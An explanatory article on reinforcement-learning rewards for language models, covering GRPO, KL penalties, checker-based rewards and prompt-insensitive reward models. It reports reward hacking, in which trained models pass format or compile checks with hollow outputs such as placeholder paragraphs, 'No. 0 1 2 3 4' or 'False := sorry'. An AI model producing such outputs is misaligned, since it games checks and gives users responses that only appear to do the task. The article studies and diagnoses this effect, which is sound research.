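# Measuring whether responses follow the prompt in rewards for language model training

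## The parts of a training reward, with one example

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, and then, usually, to imitate example answers. Many developers then add a stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes its own responses to a set of prompts, some procedure gives each response a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward responses more likely. The reward is nearly all the information the model gets at this stage about what counts as a good response, so training does little to protect any quality the reward doesn't measure.

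Some rewards measure very little of what the user wanted. For example, a program can count the bullets or words in a response without using the prompt, so a response can pass this test without answering the question. The problem is to measure whether a response does what its prompt asked and include that measurement in the reward.

A prompt often has two parts. The request, written x, is the task, such as "explain how a refrigerator works". A constraint, written c, is a condition on the form or wording of the response, such as "in exactly three sentences". *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) builds its training prompts by taking an instruction from a public dataset and appending one or more constraints that a short Python function can test.

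The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a distribution over responses. Training changes the probabilities that the model assigns, at each step, to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The model draws each token according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield many different responses.

### From scores to an update

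Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for using scores to change a model's probabilities. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training a model on mathematics problems. The older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network of about the same size as the policy to estimate what score to expect. GRPO instead draws several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average.

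Suppose the policy writes G responses to a prompt and they receive rewards r₁ to r_G. Each response then gets an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation. *ClawGym II* (2026), a paper on training agents, gives the formula in full:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}$$

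The ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Take four responses with rewards 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average is 0.5, and their differences from it are 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The squared differences average 0.065, so the standard deviation is about 0.255. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. The update makes the first response more likely and the last two less likely, and has no direct effect on the second. *SVoT* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning, describes this as the policy learning to assign higher probability to higher-advantage responses.

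Only comparisons within the group matter here. Adding 10 to all four rewards does not change the advantages. Ignoring ε, neither does shrinking the gaps between the rewards a hundredfold, to give 0.509, 0.505, 0.504 and 0.502, so a trivial difference between responses can push the policy as hard as a large one. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation page for this method in the company's training library, describes a setting that drops the division by the standard deviation. The setting exists because of evidence that the division biases training according to question difficulty.

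If all four rewards are equal, every numerator is zero and so is every advantage. The group's rewards then do not change the policy, whether the four responses are all excellent or all worthless. According to *RePO* (2025), a paper on reusing earlier samples in training, this happens most when tasks are far too easy or far too hard, and when the policy's responses have little variety. It is common enough that Hugging Face's library logs the fraction of samples that come from such groups.

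The advantages then enter an objective, which the algorithm tries to make as large as possible:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in response i, and ρ is the probability the updated policy assigns to a token, divided by the probability assigned by the policy that generated the response. When the advantage is positive, raising ρ raises the objective, up to a limit set by the clip. For example, with δ = 0.2, the objective stops rising once a token becomes 1.2 times as likely in one round, or, if the advantage is negative, once it becomes 0.8 times as likely.

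Every token in a response carries the same advantage A_i. In the basic form of the method there is one score per response, and GRPO has no means of telling which sentence earned it. If a response scores well because of its second sentence, the update also makes its ninth sentence more likely, even if the ninth is filler. (*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately.)

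The last term, βD, is the KL penalty. It charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates it as

$$D = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

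where π_θ and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give that token. If they agree, D is zero. If the policy has come to find the token twice as likely as the reference policy does, D is 0.5 + 0.693 − 1, or about 0.19, and with the paper's β of 0.04 the charge is a little under 0.008.

The KL penalty does not test whether a response answers the request. It can only preserve the reference policy's existing tendency to answer requests. Many training runs now omit the penalty. Hugging Face sets β to zero by default and describes leaving the penalty out as common practice, citing several studies that found it inessential. Pyatkin and colleagues also set β to zero when they train models that have had no earlier instruction tuning. In such a run, only the reward can tie the response to the request.

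GRPO can still work well. *DeepSeekMath* used it with 64 responses per question to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. But a mathematics problem has an answer to compare responses against, unlike most requests to explain something.

### Where the score comes from

GRPO accepts any number as a reward. The quick-start example in Hugging Face's documentation trains a small model using the number of different letters in each response as the reward. The page labels this a dummy function, for demonstration only, but the training code uses its output the same way it would use a score from a careful assessment.

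Of the scorers in serious use, a checker takes the least compute. It is a program that tests a response for a constraint and returns pass or fail. A checker always gives the same result for the same response, but it can test only what a programmer has written as code. "At least 300 words" is easy to write as code, while "explains the cause" is not.

A reward model is a language model that developers train on preference data, typically comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. The model learns what the score should measure from the comparisons, not from an explicit definition.

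A judge is also a language model, but it takes its instructions from a prompt. The prompt might ask for a score from one to ten, or for a yes or no answer on whether a response meets some criterion.

Judges often work from a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for one particular prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a judge, called a verifier, marks each criterion as met or not met. Criteria for what the response should have carry positive weights, and criteria for what it should avoid carry negative ones. A formula combines the marks into one number between 0 and 1, which the training algorithm, GRPO, uses as the reward.

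### Form, required content, unwanted content

It helps to sort rewards by the question they put to a response, whichever scorer does the work.

One part of a training reward can check whether a response has the right form, and a reward that checks only this is a structure-only reward. Hugging Face's documentation gives an example, a function that returns 1 if a response consists of a reasoning part and an answer part, each inside the correct tags, and 0 otherwise. The page tests it on two responses. One works out (1 + 2) × 4 = 12 inside the tags and scores 1. The other works out (3 + 1) × 2 = 8 without tags and scores 0, although 8 is correct. The function does not use the prompt, so a response with a wrong answer would also score 1 if its tags were correct.

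A reward can also measure whether a response contains the required content. For arithmetic problems, this only requires comparing the final answer with the known one. A recipe for training reasoning models in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses two reward functions, one for accuracy and one for format. For an open-ended request, someone has to decide what a good response must contain, and a grader then has to read the response and check for it.

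The remaining question is whether the response contains anything it shouldn't, such as a false statement, a digression or the same point made four times. This question is easy to leave out of a reward. The rubric format that Mahmoud and colleagues describe allows negative weights for such content, but every weight in the datasets they trained on is positive, so a response could lose credit only for leaving something out.

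### The bridge example

The following example is invented for illustration, and nobody has trained a model on it. The prompt is:

"Explain why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell in 1940. Answer as a bulleted list."

The first sentence is the request and the second is the constraint. The bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November. Suppose the prompt's writer also listed four points a response should make, each worth a quarter of the content score: the wind, the twisting of the deck, the flexible deck with its solid side girders, and the wind-tunnel testing of later bridges.

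The historical record supports all four. Structure magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* quotes the investigators' report, which blamed excessive oscillations caused by wind and made possible by the structure's extraordinary flexibility. WSDOT, the state transportation department, describes the mechanism in *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*. The deck was very narrow for its length, at a ratio of 1 to 72, and the solid plate girders along it, 8 feet deep, caught the wind. On the morning of the collapse a cable band slipped, the up-and-down motion turned into twisting, and the twisting reinforced itself until the structure failed. The 1950 replacement had a deeper and wider stiffening truss instead of the solid girder, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *Tacoma Narrows Bridges*. The United States government now requires a wind-tunnel analysis for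 every bridge it helps to fund.

WSDOT notes that engineers still disagree about parts of the explanation, which is one reason to keep the four points coarse. The point about wind tunnels is open to a fair objection, since testing done after the collapse cannot have caused it, and a response could answer the request well without mentioning it. The point is on the list because ignorance of aerodynamics was part of the explanation, and because real lists contain inessential points like this one. A list of required points is one person's view of what the request called for, and it can include points that the request didn't require.

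Here are four responses that a policy might write. Where a bullet is not a full sentence, it counts as one.

| Response | What it contains | Length | Required points stated | Sentences needed and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sound) | One sentence each on the wind, the twisting, and the flexible deck with solid girders; a fourth notes that the bridge was only four months old | 4 sentences | 3 of 4 | 3 |
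| B (hollow) | "There was an important first reason." "A second reason also played a part." "A final reason completes the picture." | 3 placeholder bullets | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| C (keyword list) | "Wind." "Twisting deck." "Flexible deck, solid side girders." "Wind-tunnel testing." | 4 bullets | 0 of 4, though it names all four topics | 0 |
| D (padded) | One sentence on each required point, and twelve more that repeat them or wander off to the bridge's nickname, its cost and the dog that died in the collapse | 16 sentences | 4 of 4 | 4 |

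B is a hollow response, meaning that it looks like an answer but gives no reasons. C is harder to classify. Someone who already knows the story could reconstruct it from those four bullets, but C states none of the points, because it makes no claim about what the wind did or why the girders mattered. D makes every point but buries them in padding, which is material that lengthens a response without helping to answer the request. Sensible readers could disagree about whether D is better than A, but both are plainly better than B.

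A checker now scores each response 1 if every line starts with a bullet mark, and 0 otherwise. A, B, C and D are all bulleted lists, so each scores 1.

If these four responses are the group, their average reward is 1, the standard deviation is 0, and every advantage is 0. With β at zero, this group produces no update and leaves the policy as likely to write B as before. Adding the checker's score to another reward would not change that reward's effect on this group, because a constant added to every response's reward leaves the advantages unchanged. Any preference for A over B has to come from a reward that depends on what the bullets contain.

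## Why a reward that checks only structure loses the request

The checker in the bridge example takes two inputs, a response and the rule about bullets. Its score is r(c, y), a function of the constraint c and the response y, and the request x does not appear in it. Replace the question about the bridge with one about refrigerators, keep the instruction to use bullets, and all four responses keep their scores. (Some constraints do refer to the prompt's wording, such as an instruction to repeat part of it. The checker then tests the copying, and still doesn't test the answer.)

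A reward that checks only structure may not do any harm. The policy could usually answer requests before reinforcement learning began, and the reward doesn't penalize it for continuing to do so. Whether it continues depends on the KL penalty and on how easily a response that doesn't answer the request passes the check compared with one that does.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose that training could find the best possible policy π for a single prompt, where "best" means the highest average reward after subtracting the KL penalty:

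$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(c,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)}\right]$$

E is an average over the policy's responses, and the second average is the KL divergence from the reference policy. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly published training recipe, uses an objective of this form, with a reward of 10 for a response that passes verification and 0 otherwise.

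Since both terms are averages over the same responses, they combine into one:

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)\,e^{\,r(c,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Dividing it by its own total, Z, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x,c)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)\,e^{\,r(c,y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,c)\,e^{\,r(c,y)/\beta}$$

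The objective then equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

The best policy is therefore the reference policy, reweighted by a factor that depends only on the score. Take any two responses and compare their probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x,c)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x,c)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x,c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x,c)}\;e^{\,(r(c,y_1)-r(c,y_2))/\beta}$$

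If one passes and the other fails, the last factor is e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If both pass, the factor is 1, and the ratio is the same as in the reference policy. Responses A and B from the bridge example both pass the bullet check, so if the reference policy is fifty times as likely to write A, the sound response, as B, the hollow one, the best policy is too. The request affects the result only through π_ref. The same is true for any other reward that doesn't vary with the request, including a learned reward model that receives the prompt but barely uses it.

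As β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches the reference policy restricted to passing responses. When β is exactly zero, the objective is just the pass rate, and every distribution over passing responses reaches the maximum of 1. A policy that always writes B then scores as well as one that always writes A. Which of these policies a training run produces depends on where it starts, how the algorithm updates it and when the developers stop.

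GRPO doesn't follow this ideal exactly, because it averages the penalty over tokens and standardises rewards within each group, and real runs stop long before any optimum. The formula shows the direction of training, but a real policy may stop short of π* or, as some of the evidence below suggests, end up at a worse policy.

### How selection favours hollow responses

Keeping the reference policy's preferences among passing responses sounds harmless, but passing responses may be an unrepresentative sample of what the reference policy writes.

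Suppose that 10% of a model's responses to a prompt are hollow and 90% are full answers. The constraint is awkward, so full answers satisfy it only 20% of the time, while hollow ones satisfy it 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 responses, 90 of the 100 hollow ones and 180 of the 900 full ones pass, so a third of the passing responses are hollow. Discarding the failures has more than tripled the hollow share, although no step compared a hollow response with a full one.

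The KL penalty controls how far this goes. With the same invented figures, the formula for π* gives:

| β | Responses that pass | Responses that are hollow |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 27% | 10% |
| 1 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 25% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 33% |

The values in the two columns rise together, and no value of β raises one without the other. A developer who watches only the pass rate would see it improve steadily down the table.

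Much of the change is an improvement. Before training, only 18% of responses were full answers that also met the constraint, compared with 67% in the last row of the table. This is much better for a user who can't use a response that breaks the constraint. Selection alone has mixed results, and it would not change the share of hollow responses if hollow and full responses passed equally often. It does more damage when the constraint is harder. If full answers passed 5% of the time instead of 20%, two thirds of passing responses would be hollow.

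The same thing happens when the bridge prompt has a second constraint, "use at most 20 words". Response B has 19 words and C, the keyword list, has 10, so both pass. A has four full sentences and D, the padded response, has sixteen, so both exceed the limit. If a response must meet both constraints to score 1, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are −1, 1, 1 and −1. GRPO now makes B more likely and A less likely.

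A good answer can fit within the limit. The two bullets "Wind twisted the deck until it broke" and "The deck was too flexible, and its solid girders caught the wind" total 19 words and state three of the four required points. But GRPO can reward such a response only after the policy writes it, and even then it would earn the same reward as B.

### The missing term in Bayes' rule

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, reach the gap by another route. They start from the goal, which is a response that is probable given both the request and the constraint, and break its probability into parts with Bayes' rule. As an equality of two products, the rule is

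$$p(c\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,c)=p(y\mid x)\;p(c\mid y,x)$$

The factor p(c | x) is the same for every response. Dividing by it and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid y,x)+\log p(y\mid x)+\text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is high when the response meets the constraint, and the second is high when the response is a likely reply to the request without the constraint. Someone asked only the question about the bridge would rarely reply "There was an important first reason", so B scores low on the second term however high it scores on the first.

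Training on checkers uses the share of constraints that a response meets:

$$r(c,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i(c_i,y)$$

Here v_i is 1 if the response meets constraint c_i and 0 otherwise, so a response that meets three of five constraints earns 0.6. Yoon and colleagues treat this as a programmable substitute for the first term, though a loose one, since a strict reading would give that response no credit. Their main point, which doesn't depend on how close the substitute is, is that the reward contains nothing that corresponds to log p(y | x).

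The KL penalty partly restores the second term. The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy in place of p(y | x) and the exponential of the reward in place of p(c | y, x). The match is imperfect because the reference policy is conditioned on the constraint as well as the request, and may already write hollow responses when a constraint is hard. The penalty's effect also depends on β. Yoon and colleagues trained with β at 0.001, which is so small that the reward for a full pass outweighs a very large departure from the reference policy.

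The second term doesn't define quality either, because a dull, repetitive response can be very probable. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded likelihood directly, the policy learned to repeat itself. To fix this, they propose rewarding likelihood only within a range.

### Tulu 3 and the IFBench paper

Researchers saw the effect in training runs well before anyone wrote down this decomposition. In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) credit *Tulu 3* with the first study of it. They also describe their own example, in which a prompt asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and the model returns "<<title>>".

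The *Tulu 3* recipe included about 15,000 prompts with checkable constraints and a similar number of mathematics problems. In trial runs on the constraint prompts alone, *Tulu 3* lowered β in steps from 0.1 to 0.01. The policy moved further from its starting point as β fell, and at 0.01 it had, according to the report, stopped producing meaningful content.

The report also includes some responses from a run at β = 0.1 as a healthy contrast. Most are reasonable, but one prompt asked for the length of a pen in centimetres, in five paragraphs with dividers between them, and the response was only "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to 5, with no length given. Even the heavier penalty did not rule out a response without content when the formatting constraint made one easy to produce.

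The released model avoided most of this because its developers compared saved versions and chose one from before the end of the run. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, an older test with 25 kinds of checkable constraint, rose only from 81.1 to 82.4, and its average across all the tests also rose slightly. Some trial runs reached 84.8 on IFEval but tended to do worse on other tests.

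Pyatkin and colleagues found that many models did well on IFEval's familiar constraints and badly on new ones, so they built IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new kinds of constraint and 300 prompts. Its requests come from real conversations with chatbots, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. Typical constraints are to include exactly N numbers or to keep a ratio of two statements to every question. Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models on a separate set of constraints, with checkers as the reward.

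Applied to a Tulu 3 model that had not had it before, this kind of training raised the IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and the IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary open-ended prompts with those of another model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the score fell only from 84.3 to 83.2, so the model mostly kept its ability to work through problems.

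They then removed the constraints from the IFEval and IFBench prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well the responses to the full prompts answered what was left. It rated the responses from before training higher on both benchmarks. In one example, the prompt was a problem about the price of potted flowers, with added demands for at least 972 words, certain keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model repeated the keywords in bold, over and over. The response is hollow, and it is very long because the constraints called for length.

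Developers still use checkable constraints despite these results. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, includes a stage with 14,000 prompts whose constraints can all be tested in Python.

### Frontier models on IFBench

IFBench is also commonly used to compare finished models, and its scores, like the reward, don't measure whether a response fulfills the request. According to Yoon and colleagues, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, assesses instruction following solely by IFBench's constraint scores.

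The researchers had several of the most capable current models answer the IFBench requests, first without the constraints and then with them. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the request, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

All the models did well on the requests alone. Their ratings fell when constraints were added, and fell most for the models with the highest constraint scores. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation. The judges rated its substantive explanation 9.33 without the constraint. When the constraint was added, it responded "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passes IFBench because it contains exactly five numbers, but the judges rated it 2.00.

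Comparing the same model with and without the constraint rules out the possibility that the model couldn't answer the question. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the drop, because a constraint can make any answer worse, even a careful human writer's, and the models differ in many ways besides their training rewards. However, Yoon and colleagues note that models trained by reinforcement learning to follow instructions tend to combine high constraint scores with low quality.

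The OLMo 3 family allows a closer comparison because its developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier versions come from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. In all three model pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. Its responses were also less likely under the DPO version as replies to the request alone, and this likelihood is the second term that the reward leaves out. The training between the two versions covered other tasks as well, so the checkers may not be the only cause.

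### Training on the checkers alone

To isolate the cause, Yoon and colleagues trained models with only the checker reward. The five configurations were Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without written reasoning before the answer, and the Tulu 3 model with 8 billion. Each of the 95,373 training prompts had one to five constraints, and GRPO compared eight responses per prompt.

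On average, constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, and response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in every configuration. The smallest model without reasoning shows what went with it:

| Qwen3-1.7B, without reasoning | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | 22.22 | 41.44 |
| Response quality (1–10) | 3.98 | 2.16 |
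| Average log-likelihood per token, given the request alone | −1.50 | −5.91 |
| Response length in tokens | 485 | 152 |

The log-likelihoods in the third row are easier to understand as probabilities. Given only the request, the reference policy would assign a typical token of the response a probability of about 22% at −1.50 and about 0.3% at −5.91. By that measure, the trained model's responses are very different from what it would have written for the same request before training.

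Language models judged quality in all of these experiments. A single judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the trained models, and its instructions listed depth and creativity among the criteria. Such a judge will probably mark down a short response even when brevity is reasonable. It may also mark down the visible effects of obeying a constraint, such as an emoji after every sentence, if it rates the response against the request alone. These biases could exaggerate the fall in quality but are unlikely to account for all of it, because the likelihood figure doesn't come from a judge and the individual examples are hard to interpret as anything but a real decline.

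The harm was greatest for constraints on individual words, such as limits on repeating them, which the models had found hardest to meet. For these constraints, training improved satisfaction the most, reduced quality the most and made responses markedly shorter. The selection argument predicts this pattern, since few full answers meet a hard constraint. In the earlier Tulu 3 run by Pyatkin and colleagues, the pass rate on IFBench's word constraints rose from 7.0% to 48.1%. Because so few responses passed at the start, the policy had little to learn from except the few that happened to pass.

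A stronger KL penalty should protect quality but limit learning, and it did both. Yoon and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model at seven values of β between 0 and 0.05. At 0.05, quality was 3.98, the same as before training, but the penalty had prevented almost all of the learning. Constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, about 4% of the gain achieved at 0.001. As in the table of invented figures, β affects both quality and constraint satisfaction.

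### Evidence of more than selection

Yoon and colleagues report a breakdown that helps show whether selection alone explains the fall in quality. They split the cases in which the trained policy passed by whether the original policy had also passed. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points where the original policy had failed and 1.26 points where both had passed.

Their printed examples include one case of each kind:

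| Request and constraint | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Define four musical terms as a list, with "!?!?" in place of bullets | Four one-sentence definitions without the marks. Fails; quality 5 | The four terms, each after a "!?!?", with no definitions. Passes; quality 1 |
| Explain a Python function without using any word more than five times | A short, clear explanation. Passes; quality 7 | The single word "config". Passes; quality 1 |

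Selection could produce the first kind of change. In the invented example, nearly 99% of the failing responses were full answers, but only 67% of the passing ones were. Replacing failing responses with passing ones therefore lowers quality somewhat on average, even if training only filters.

The second kind is harder to explain this way. If training only filtered, the new policy would be the old one restricted to passing responses. For any given prompt, passing responses from before and after training would then come from the same distribution, and the average difference between them would be zero. The measured difference was −1.26, which suggests that training also shifted the policy toward worse responses among those that pass. This is an inference from the published averages. Yoon and colleagues report the decline but don't make this argument.

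One plausible mechanism is that a policy can't adjust the probability of every response separately. All its responses come from the same network, so making one terse response more likely also pushes the others towards terseness. In the extreme case, the policy can only choose how often to be hollow, and cannot pick out the full answers that happen to pass. In the invented example, the hollow style earns 0.9 on average and the full style earns 0.2. At β = 0.1 the best policy is then hollow 99% of the time, compared with 33% without this restriction. At β = 0 it is always hollow and passes 90% of the time, the highest rate available to it, whereas an unrestricted policy would always pass.

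Two other facts fit this account. IFBench's constraints were not in the training set, so the policy had never been rewarded for meeting them, and its behavior on the test reflected a more general habit. AlpacaEval's prompts have no added constraints, yet the Tulu 3 model's score there fell by 12 points after training on checkers. A general drift towards low-effort responses would explain that drop, while filtering for particular constraints would not obviously do so.

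Yoon and colleagues tested the models at a lower sampling temperature than they used in training, which weakens the argument. A lower temperature concentrates each policy on its most probable responses, so even pure filtering could produce a nonzero average difference. A cleaner test would draw many responses to each prompt from the original policy at the training temperature, keep the passing ones, and compare their quality with that of the trained policy's passing responses.

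### Formal statements that only have to compile

The clearest published case comes from autoformalization, a task outside constraint following that translates ordinary mathematics into a language a computer can check, such as Lean. Lean's compiler checks whether a statement is well formed, but not whether it means the same as the original problem.

In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) train models for this task with GRPO and no KL penalty. Their normal reward is 1 if the statement compiles and passes a language model's check for consistency with the original problem, and 0 otherwise. As a test, they removed the consistency check and rewarded compilation alone.

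The model soon learned to give the same simple statement for every problem. One problem asked for a proof that a holomorphic function, a kind of smooth function of complex numbers, must be constant if its imaginary part is constant. The model's formal version was a theorem name followed by "False := sorry". In Lean, "sorry" fills the place of a missing proof, so the line compiles even though it asserts a contradiction without proving it. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, 100% of the model's statements compiled, but none passed the consistency check.

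The form of the reward may explain why the collapse was more complete here than in the IFBench experiments. With checkable constraints, c varies from one prompt to the next, so a policy must at least attend to that part of the prompt. A compiler applies the same test to every response, so the score depends on neither x nor a changing c. A single fixed response can therefore get the maximum score on every training prompt, and at β = 0 nothing in the objective penalizes it.

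Huang and colleagues also removed the compiler and kept the consistency check. The model then copied the problem's ordinary English into its response, which passed the consistency check 74.66% of the time but compiled only 0.27% of the time. With both checks, about 36% of its statements compiled, far fewer than with the compiler-only reward, but these statements were real attempts at the problems.

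Evaluations of autoformalization have the same gap as constraint scores on IFBench. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) reports that most work on autoformalization tests only whether the statements compile. A model that wrote "False := sorry" for every problem would get a perfect score on such a test.

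## Learned reward models that barely use the prompt

Unlike a checker for bullets, which never receives the request, a learned reward model takes both the prompt and the response, so it could give a low score to a good answer to the wrong question. Whether it does depends on its training, and a model can do well in the usual training without using the prompt.

### How the prompt drops out of the training loss

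Each example in preference data holds a prompt x, a response y_w that an annotator preferred, and a response y_l that the annotator rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that one response beats the other:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model r to reduce the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the pairs:

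$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

A gap of 0 costs 0.693, and a gap of 2.5 in the right direction costs 0.079.

To see where the prompt can drop out, write the score as a sum of three parts:

$$r(x,y)=s(y)+m(x,y)+C(x)$$

Here s depends only on the response, C only on the prompt, and m on how well the two match. C(x) is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and the gap is the difference in s plus the difference in m. If s alone makes the gap wide, the loss is low even when m is zero everywhere, in which case the model ranks responses without using the prompt.

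Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, explain why the data rarely correct this. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) So many responses are possible that a given pair usually appears with only one prompt, and no other example shows the same pair with the opposite label. Both responses also usually attempt the same request, so being on topic does little to separate the winner from the loser, while detail, tone or length may separate them easily.

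The loss also has a smaller gradient as the gap grows. The gradient's magnitude with respect to the gap is 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and 0.076 at a gap of 2.5. If features of the response alone produce a gap of 2.5 early in training, less than a sixth of the original gradient is left for learning how well the response matches the prompt.

A score that ignores the prompt still has some use. The hollow Response B in the bridge example is a bad answer to almost any question, and s(y) can capture that. So this kind of reward model may well penalize the hollow responses that a bullet checker accepts. It fails on responses that would be good answers to a different prompt.

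### A swap test on the bridge prompt

One way to detect the problem is to keep the responses, replace the prompt with another one and score them again. Suppose two reward models give identical scores to the four bridge responses. A tester then replaces the prompt with "Explain how a refrigerator works. Answer as a bulleted list." All the scores here are invented:

| Response | Bridge prompt, either model | Refrigerator prompt, insensitive model | Refrigerator prompt, sensitive model |
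|---|---|---|---|
| A (sound) | 2.1 | 1.9 | −2.2 |
| B (hollow) | −0.4 | −0.5 | −1.9 |
| C (keyword list) | −1.3 | −1.4 | −2.3 |
| D (padded) | 2.8 | 2.6 | −2.0 |

The tester should compare the gaps between scores rather than single scores. A model could lower all four scores just because its C(x) is lower for refrigerator prompts, regardless of whether the responses match the prompt. Under the bridge prompt, A scores 2.5 higher than B. After the swap, the insensitive model still scores A 2.4 higher, even though A's four sentences are about a bridge and the prompt is now about a refrigerator, while the sensitive model scores A 0.3 lower than B.

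The difference also affects training. If the four responses form a GRPO group, their advantages are 0.77, −0.71, −1.24 and 1.18 for the bridge prompt. With the insensitive model, they are 0.76, −0.70, −1.24 and 1.18 for the refrigerator prompt. The update would reinforce the bridge story almost as strongly when the question is about refrigerators as when it is about the bridge. A policy rarely goes that far off topic, so in practice the harm is more likely on requests with a detail that is easy to miss.

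Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public reward model, on two datasets from its own training. When they replaced each prompt with random prompts from the same dataset, the reward gaps between responses still centred on their original values. They note that some models with this problem get top results on common benchmarks.

### Prompt-free and prompt-related reward

To measure the problem during training, Mao and colleagues split the score into a prompt-free reward, which stays the same for a given response whatever the prompt, and a prompt-related reward, which is the rest. Since the loss depends only on gaps, they split the gap:

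$$\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)=\Delta r_{\text{related}}(x,y_1,y_2)+\Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)$$

Averaging each response's score over many prompts, the obvious way to find the prompt-free part, can let a few huge score gaps between responses outweigh many small ones. In one counterexample, y₁ scores 1,000,000 and y₂ scores 0 for one prompt in a thousand, while y₁ scores 0 and y₂ scores 1 for all the others. The averages are 1,000 for y₁ and 0.999 for y₂, so y₁ looks far better, although the model ranks y₂ higher for 99.9% of prompts. Averages can also mislead when the two responses are paired with different sets of prompts, because the arbitrary offsets C(x) don't cancel.

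Their method averages preferences, which always lie between 0 and 1. It looks for the prompt-free gap that, once subtracted, leaves the model with no overall favourite:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\mid y_1,y_2}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)-\Delta r_{\text{free}}(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big]=\tfrac12$$

The left side falls steadily as the prompt-free gap rises, so a computer can solve for the gap by repeatedly halving an interval. In the counterexample, the gap is about −0.998, which correctly favours y₂.

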